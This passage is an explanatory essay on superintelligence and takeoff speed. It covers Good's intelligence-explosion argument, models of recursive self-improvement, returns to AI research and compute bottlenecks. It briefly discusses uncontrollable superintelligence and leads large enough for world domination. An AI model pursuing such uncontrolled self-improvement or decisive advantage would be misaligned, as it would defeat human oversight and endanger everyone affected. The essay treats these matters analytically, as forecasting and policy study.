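# Superintelligence, rapid takeoff and the value of being first to a discovery

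## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, including scientific research. Writers on AI have argued since the late 1950s about what would happen to science if somebody built it. One view is that it would discover within a few years what would otherwise have taken people centuries. If so, any scientific lead that a country, company or laboratory had built up beforehand would soon matter little.

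Suppose one country is thirty years ahead in ordinary science, with better medicines, batteries and aircraft, while a second has put its effort into AI and is the first to build a system that outdoes every human researcher. If this system does ten years' worth of research in a year and the first country continues at the old rate, the second country gains nine years on its rival every year and catches up after three years and four months. If the system does a hundred years' worth in a year, catching up takes less than four months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which is roughly the tenfold rate. Scientific progress can't really be measured in years, and a country can be ahead in one field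 and behind in another. But the example shows that the value of a thirty-year lead depends on how much AI speeds up research, so two people who both expect very capable AI can value that lead very differently.

### Good's "last invention"

The best-known form of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

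Good adds a condition in the same sentence. The machine is the last necessary invention provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. According to the technology site Gizmodo, people who quote the passage almost always drop the condition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) does so in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he puts a full stop after "ever make". The condition matters a good deal in the story of the two countries, because if the second country cannot control its system, it has a better scientist nearby but not one it can direct.

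Good was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine. The paper's first sentence reads "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already predicted that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

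Good's 1965 argument establishes less than people often take from it. Even if a better designer can always design a still better one, it doesn't follow that each improvement is large or arrives quickly. If every machine were one per cent better than the last and took twice as long to design, progress would become very slow. Yudkowsky notes that many have since questioned what Good called unquestionable. Good's definition also covers only intellectual activities, whereas developing a vaccine requires injecting people and waiting to see who falls ill. Finally, Good wrote about "man" as a single party, so his argument does not address a situation in which one country has the machine and its neighbour does not.

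### Superintelligence, mastery of science and explosions

Writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to that year's question from the website Edge, required a mind of general ability that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in all the kinds of thinking that matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, uses almost the same threshold: "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Bostrom (2014), in his book *Superintelligence*, added a far higher threshold, strong superintelligence, which is well beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A system could outdo the best chemist alive without outdoing all chemists together, and the gap between those two points could be short or long.

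Mastery of science is the ability to find, quickly and without human help, most of what can be discovered and built with the resources at hand. In the Edge answer, Bostrom came close to treating it as part of what superintelligence means. He reasoned that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than people are, so it could quickly develop many technologies that are possible in theory, such as molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes. But the definition guarantees only the ideas, not that they can be built quickly. An AI could design an excellent particle accelerator and still have to wait for someone to dig the tunnel. Whether mastery of science comes quickly after superintelligence is therefore an empirical question, and using separate terms avoids assuming the answer.

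The feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement, is the process in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Such a loop can have very little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of Google making its search engine ten per cent faster. If its employees spend half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The loop becomes powerful only near what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work rather than other people's. An intelligence explosion is a phase in which the loop makes AI progress accelerate.

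A technology explosion is a large acceleration of science and technology, driven by AI systems that do research. Yudkowsky warns against confusing it with an intelligence explosion, using an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson modelled an economy that can run scanned human brains as software and so turn computers directly into skilled labour. In his model, the world economy doubles within months, even though nobody is smarter than an existing human and nobody designs anyone smarter.

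### How fast is a "fast" takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Bostrom measured it from the point when a machine equals a representative human adult to the point when it reaches strong superintelligence, and he classified the possible lengths by how much people could do in the meantime. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and could be over before anyone notices. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond, though mostly with existing laws and security systems, and those running the project might keep it secret. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train experts and negotiate treaties. The scheme does not classify takeoffs that last weeks. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, but granted that fast and moderate takeoffs have no historical precedent.

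Usage has changed since then. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast takeoff as one in which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of fully automating its own research, and a slow takeoff as one in which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. Both would be "moderate" by Bostrom's definitions. "Fast" now usually means about a year or less, though in a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA it still means days or even hours.

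Besides using different thresholds, writers have measured takeoff between different start and end points. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy mainly measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than twenty years. He guessed that the later step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, at a time when algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of performance needs) was already doubling about once a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) started instead from an AI that can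 do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median estimate of the time from there to superintelligence was about a year, with wide margins of error.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI equals a representative adult | AI far exceeds all humanity combined | Fast: up to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or more |
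| Open Philanthropy, main measure | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | About 3 years |
| Open Philanthropy, second measure | AI equals professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI very significantly surpasses them | Under a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI outdoes the best company coders | Superintelligence | About a year |

So the same person may believe both that "takeoff will take three years" and that "takeoff will take less than a year."

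### The claim in four steps

Laid out in order, the claim that superintelligence would wipe out earlier leads in science runs like this:

1. AI comes to match human AI researchers.
2. AI progress then accelerates sharply.
3. The resulting AI achieves mastery of science in general.
4. Whoever has it first stays ahead.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41 per cent chance.

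AI could match human AI researchers without a sharp acceleration in progress. Yudkowsky compares this case to a uranium pile in which k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below one, so the reaction dies out. The counterpart in AI is an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns diminish so steeply that millions of artificial von Neumanns get only slightly more done than one. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical about the risk of an AI catastrophe hold a related view. According to Planned Obsolescence, they think automated research might speed things up modestly, or might be needed just to keep progress at its old pace.

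AI progress could also accelerate without the rest of science keeping up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a technology explosion, but an uneven one. It expects the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics. A country with highly advanced AI might solve major open problems in number theory and still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish.

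The last step concerns rivals. Suppose a competitor gets the same AI six months later. If the AI does ten years of research per year, the leader gains about four and a half years of ordinary science in that time. Leads of that size are familiar, and copying, trade or theft might close this one. To turn six months into two centuries, the AI would have to work at four hundred times the old pace. Cotra has this sort of case in mind when she says that a six-month lead could probably give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Progress could also be very rapid without anyone gaining a large lead. Yudkowsky calls this "intelligence combustion", with k only a little above one. The economy comes to double every month to a year, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the total.

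Science might speed up a great deal even if AI progress only continued at its existing pace, because the number of AI researchers could grow so quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that the efficiency of running AI was improving about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running it was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, while the world's total research effort was growing by less than 5 per cent a year. If those trends lasted past the point where AI does as much research as people do, a technology explosion could follow without an intelligence explosion. Doubting that AI progress will accelerate is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the threat to earlier scientific leads.

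### Three meanings of an "irrelevant" discovery

Suppose a laboratory finds a new vaccine five years before superintelligence arrives. Someone who says the discovery will turn out to be irrelevant could mean three things.

The plainest meaning is that the discovery no longer gives its owner an advantage over rivals. A competitor with a superintelligence can find the same vaccine, or a better one, which ends the laboratory's head start. This is the meaning used in the story of the two countries. It concerns only the owner's position relative to rivals, since the vaccine still makes people immune whoever holds the patent.

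Another is that somebody would soon have made the discovery anyway. Bostrom treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is that of having the information sooner. If the vaccine saves 10,000 lives a year and would otherwise have arrived forty years later, finding it now saves 400,000 lives. If a superintelligence would have found it in five years, finding it now saves 50,000. The expected arrival of superintelligence thus limits what any discovery can add, and the limit falls as the date approaches. Results that people use at once can still add something, but a theorem that nobody needs this decade adds almost nothing, apart from whatever the knowledge is worth for its own sake. Bostrom therefore suggests leaving some of the eternal questions of philosophy and mathematics to more competent successors and working meanwhile on problems that need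 an answer before they arrive. *Superintelligence 29*, notes on the book's final chapter from the same reading group, adds that whoever would have solved the problem later is now free to do something else, and that the value of that other work should be counted too.

The third meaning is that the discovery no longer affects how things turn out. This is a much stronger statement and does not follow from the other two. Consider a method for keeping a superintelligence under control that its inventors publish for everyone to use. It gives them no advantage over rivals, yet it could determine whether Good's condition is met. Or consider an improvement in AI training that a competitor would have found three months later anyway. Those three months might determine which country gets superintelligence first.

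Takeoff speed also affects these meanings differently. The faster the takeoff, the sooner a general lead in science stops being an advantage. But in Bostrom's account, preparations for superintelligence matter more when takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, most earlier preparations become outdated because people find better solutions as it proceeds. In a fast one, humanity's fate essentially depends on those preparations, since there is no time to make new ones. Bostrom used "fast" to mean days at most. In a takeoff of a year or so, people could still act, but mainly with the tools and institutions they had already built.

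## How could AI that does AI research make progress speed up?

AI that can do AI research adds to the supply of research labour, and each gain in efficiency adds more. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. The second step of the claim, that AI progress accelerates, depends on which effect is stronger. Economists modelled this trade-off long before AI could do any research, and much of the recent work on the feedback loop adapts their model.

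### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Most of the argument is about the exponents λ and β.

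λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice λ is lower, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way and sometimes make the same discovery twice. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by only 41 per cent, and it takes four times as many researchers to double it. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

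β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, the "fishing-out" effect. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β were zero, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, that percentage has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth takes more and more research effort. Studies of software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), found the same.

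Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation is constant, so L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. Each time labour doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ. A^β must rise by the same factor, so efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. While labour grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as labour does, so efficiency also doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort. If a company has returns of 0.8 and doubles its research effort every year, its efficiency doubles 0.8 times a year, a rise of 74 per cent.

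### When the researchers are AI systems

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C × A

Chips that can run 10,000 AI researchers today can run 20,000 once efficiency has doubled. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose computing power, C, stays fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, meaning the returns to research exceed one, the growth rate rises with every doubling and progress accelerates. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, efficiency keeps growing exponentially at the same rate.

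Eth and Davidson used this threshold to argue that fully automated AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better software without any extra chips. Davidson and Houlden then simulated this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their main inputs are the returns to research, how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the work, how much productivity AI researchers lose by working in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

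These papers use the letter r for different quantities. Davidson and Houlden use it for the returns to research, λ/β. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities equal one when λ equals β, but otherwise they can differ. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β, which makes the returns 1.25 and the exponent 1.08.

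A machine that can design a better one creates a feedback loop, but with fixed computing power an explosion follows only if λ is larger than β. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow leaves out this condition. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, for example, every AI system designs a better successor, without end, yet each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence and make the same objection, adding that the loop can also stall when some other input to research runs short.

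Automation could still speed up progress considerably with returns below one, because AI companies keep buying chips and better AI brings in the money to buy more. Suppose the returns are 0.8 and the computing power available to AI researchers doubles every year. In the model, software efficiency eventually doubles four times a year. Research labour then doubles five times a year, once from the new chips and four times from better software, and 0.8 times five is four. If the researchers were human and their number doubled every year, efficiency would double only 0.8 times a year. This assumes that extra AI researchers don't need extra computing power for experiments, which is one of the main points in dispute. The example shows why *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, treats acceleration through software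 alone as a much more demanding condition than acceleration through software and hardware together.

### How sharp would the acceleration be?

Near the threshold between an explosion and a fizzle, the difference between the two sides is much smaller than people often imagine. Suppose efficiency starts growing at a rate of 1 per year, which would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed the same. This is close to the recent pace, which Cunningham and colleagues assume is a tripling per year. Suppose also that computing power stays fixed and only the exponent 1+λ−β varies.

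| Exponent on A | Time to first 1,024-fold gain | Growth rate by then | Time to next 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years | 2 per year | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 1 per year | 6.9 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.5 per year | 20 years |

With an exponent of 1.1, efficiency must rise about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles, and even with an exponent of 0.9 it rises about a thousandfold within a decade. After the first year, efficiency has grown 2.87-fold, 2.72-fold or 2.59-fold for exponents of 1.1, 1 and 0.9. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell those gains apart, and the paths separate widely only later.

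If the exponent stays at 1.1, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after exactly ten years. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and the date when it reaches infinity is a mathematical singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the equation might describe much of the rise but would stop fitting before efficiency became infinite.

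The returns to research, λ/β, determine whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. With the values in *GATE*, the first thousandfold gain takes 5.3 years. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, the returns would still be 1.25, but the same gain would take 3.75 years. Most published estimates give only the ratio, so even if they are correct, we can't tell from them how long a takeoff would last.

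A jump in research labour when AI research is automated may matter more than anything that happens afterwards. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies the amount of research labour by 1,000, and λ is 0.4. Progress then starts about 16 times as fast, and every time in the table shrinks by the same factor. The first thousandfold gain takes just under four months with an exponent of 1.1, and between seven and eight months with an exponent of 0.9. With these numbers, AI research could speed up enough for a fast takeoff even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain the acceleration.

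That result applies the Jones model far outside its usual range. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI point out that the model was built for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year. It has no hard limit on parallel research, so if the number of researchers goes to infinity, progress immediately becomes infinitely fast. But even an unlimited supply of the best AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which existing software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem but makes the model harder to fit to data.

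### Are the returns to research above one?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure the returns to research effort in several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each improvement adds to the engine's playing strength. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI puts the returns at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so values from about 0.5 to 1.1 fit the data reasonably well.

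For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates were all above one. But each estimate relied on a single figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years, compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. None of the estimates is statistically significantly different from one. Some also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The equation L = C × A concerns how efficiently an AI researcher runs, whereas the vision data measure how efficiently a system can be trained, and the reinforcement learning data measure how few examples it needs.

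Software looks easier to improve than the economy as a whole. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the returns for the entire US economy at about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Returns that low would rule out an acceleration from research labour alone.

A more direct method for language models is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill applied this to figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If computing power counts as two thirds of the input and staff as one third, the returns are about 0.96. When Ho and Whitfill instead used the number of published papers as the input, their central estimate for language models and its entire 90 per cent range were above one. Cunningham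 and colleagues assume that inputs and efficiency both triple each year, which makes the returns exactly one.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate by Ho in which efficiency improves tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. If inputs still only triple, the returns rise from 1 to about 2.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that some earlier analyses assumed too little software progress, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But it suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few inventions that help mainly in very large training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat such gains.

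The inputs are just as hard to measure. OpenAI builds on academic research, which its own staff numbers leave out. If academia has grown more slowly than OpenAI, then so has total research effort, and the true returns are higher than estimates based on the company's figures. Erdil and colleagues describe a more basic problem. Often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (a λ of zero). Effort obviously does make some difference, so the problem is mostly with the data, which provide very little basis for deciding between returns of 0.9 and 1.1.

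The returns for AI software are probably near one, but nobody knows whether they are above or below it. If experiments need computing power as much as Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI suggest, the effective returns fall to about a third, which would put all of their estimates below one.

### Generation time

In the equations so far, any rise in efficiency immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can start work on the next one. The generation time is the time one such cycle takes.

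The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple case in 1985. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of speeding them up. After two years the researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

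This assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking. But as Ord notes, chip makers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep the doublings coming, and there are physical limits to how fast a computer can be. The series still shows where the infinity comes from. Solomonoff's computers only double in speed at each step, but each doubling takes less time than the one before.

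Ord turns this observation into a theorem. Let A now stand for any measure of an AI system's ability, which changes only at the end of each generation. A then grows to infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added up over endlessly many generations, come to a finite total.
- A eventually passes every finite level if the generations continue for ever.

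The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations can't raise it past that ceiling. If the generation times have a finite sum and A has no ceiling, all the generations finish by some definite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

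Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time is enough, as in Solomonoff's series. Times of 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. If generations have any minimum length, even a second, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are.

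Growth can be extremely fast without ever reaching infinity. Suppose A starts at 1, and each generation takes exactly a year and adds A² to A. A then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but A is always finite. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. In the standard Jones-type equation with fixed computing power, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this results from the equation's form, and that once feedback takes time, faster-than-exponential growth normally never reaches infinity.

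A shrinking doubling time is not enough either. In the example with yearly generations, the average time A takes to double falls towards zero because each year contains more and more doublings, but the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

Whether there is a singularity is a poor guide to how fast a takeoff would be. Ord gives an example in which the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. It meets both conditions, so A reaches infinity after about a century, but the first million generations take thirteen and a half years and add only about 14 to A. In another of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in a little over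 two years. For anyone worried about a scientific lead, the first few generations matter much more than what happens after infinitely many.

Ord thinks the generation time will almost certainly reach a floor, and sketches how an intelligence explosion might then unfold. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at their own pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. This assumes that each generation improves A by a constant factor, which Ord considers plausible but does not try to establish. How low the floor is depends largely on how long it takes to train a new model.

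On this sketch, early warning signs are hard to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, ability would rise about 310-fold, but this pattern does not lead to a singularity. A few months of rising growth rates also would not show that the rise will last. They might be the start of a long acceleration or just the brief period in which generations get shorter.

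### More AI researchers, or better ones?

In these models, AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. The equation L = C × A gives the number of human-level researchers that a given stock of chips can run, so a rise in A means more researchers. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". A company with a million AI researchers as good as its best employees would have a lot of labour, but not yet superintelligence.

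Ord regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better use of their time. This is reasonable, but the model gives a lower bound only if its other assumptions are right, including the assumption that research needs only labour.

Ho and Whitfill are less sure which way the correction goes. They note that infinite copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would arguably have little effect on the world, so more copies can make up for lower ability only up to a point. The models would understate the feedback if a researcher who is twice as intelligent achieves far more than two ordinary ones, which might be the case. But intelligence has plausibly risen more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, and that would make the models overstate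 it. There is very little evidence on either point.

Intelligence is hard to measure, even when everyone agrees on which system is better. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. Whether AI is becoming more intelligent at an accelerating rate may therefore depend on the scale used. The choice of scale matters less for growth to infinity, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

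AI could also become more efficient without becoming correspondingly more intelligent. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off on other tasks, even with unlimited computing power. AI could then become extremely good at the parts of AI research with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, without becoming better than people at choosing which questions to study. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar case, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while progress in the abilities that matter to the wider economy does not accelerate.

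## What could hold the feedback loop back?

If diminishing returns were the only obstacle, the feedback loop could be very fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The pace of progress then rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Much of that speed comes from a λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in each other's way. With λ at 0.6 and the same returns, the tenfold rise takes about three years.

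Both figures are calculated as if research needed only labour, but it also needs chips to test ideas on, data to learn from and time to train each new model. AI may also be unable to do some of the research.

### Can labour make up for scarce chips?

Experimental compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, rather than to train or run the finished model. A company that automates its research gets far more labour but, at first, no more chips. How much the extra labour helps depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. A city with more buses can manage with fewer trains, so buses and trains are substitutes. Buses and drivers are complements, because a thousand drivers can't do much with ten buses.

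Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more chips per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and enough researchers can replace any number of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum speed for research however many AI researchers there are.

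That maximum could still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, with which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. But the maximum is very sensitive to σ. If labour and chips carry equal weight in the formula, it falls to fourfold at a σ of 0.67 and to twofold at 0.5.

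In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each company and year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

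Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of chips. If a new idea has to be tested at close to the size of the largest current models, each experiment takes more computing power as models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements. Better algorithms would not ease the shortage of experiments, because they stretch the computing power used for experiments and for the largest models equally. An explosion from software alone would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

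So the two versions give opposite answers, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 data points, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. If experiments and labour were perfect complements, research effort would then not have grown for a decade, even though algorithms kept improving.

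The more encouraging estimate is also shaky. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way. A value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure.

Ho and Whitfill's calculation from research spending uses the case in between, where σ is exactly 1, and cuts the returns to research to a third. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop would fizzle out. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* thought chips mattered much less, and guessed that they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This would cut the returns by only about a fifth, to between 0.9 and 1.5, and the loop might well sustain itself.

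The usual reply to the objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, make fewer mistakes and learn more from small tests. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, found that Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 got more out of the same computing power when it spent longer thinking. Going beyond the model's highest standard setting made it 1.38 times as efficient with computing power and raised the total cost by 53 per cent. The margin of error for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so that last step may not have improved efficiency at all.

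If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a single gain like this only raises the maximum speed of progress. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a discouraging pattern in which the improvements that help most in large models also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

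Past records are a poor guide to how much progress depends on labour and how much on computing power, because the two grew together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They would also test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still do well in large ones. A test at the frontier needs enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using teams of AI agents in place of human teams, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

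### Training takes months

The generation time includes the time it takes to train a new model, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a large training run takes three months or more. A company that trains every model from scratch would then get at most four generations a year, however good its ideas were.

Developers can get round this in two ways. They can keep improving an existing model by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools. They can also use gains in efficiency to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can produce an equally good model in six weeks instead of three months. But because the doubling has gone into saving time, the new model is no better than the old one would have been.

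Davidson and Houlden estimated how much the need for shorter training runs would slow progress. In a typical accelerating case, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training time must also halve whenever the pace doubles, it takes six doublings, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. Adding this rule to their simulation changed the results by no more than two percentage points. The chance of very rapid progress rose slightly, because the rule also lets training runs lengthen again once progress slows, which frees efficiency gains for making better models.

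The rule sets no minimum length for a training run, but there must be one. Nobody knows how far a company can improve one model before it has to start again, either. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either limit would matter. They could matter a lot in a takeoff of about a year, because three-month runs would leave time for only a handful of new models, and each would have to be much better than the last.

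### The tasks AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do nine weeks of the work instantly. The remaining work still takes a week, so the project goes at most ten times as fast, however clever the AI is. If AI could instantly do 99 per cent of the work, the project would go at most a hundred times as fast.

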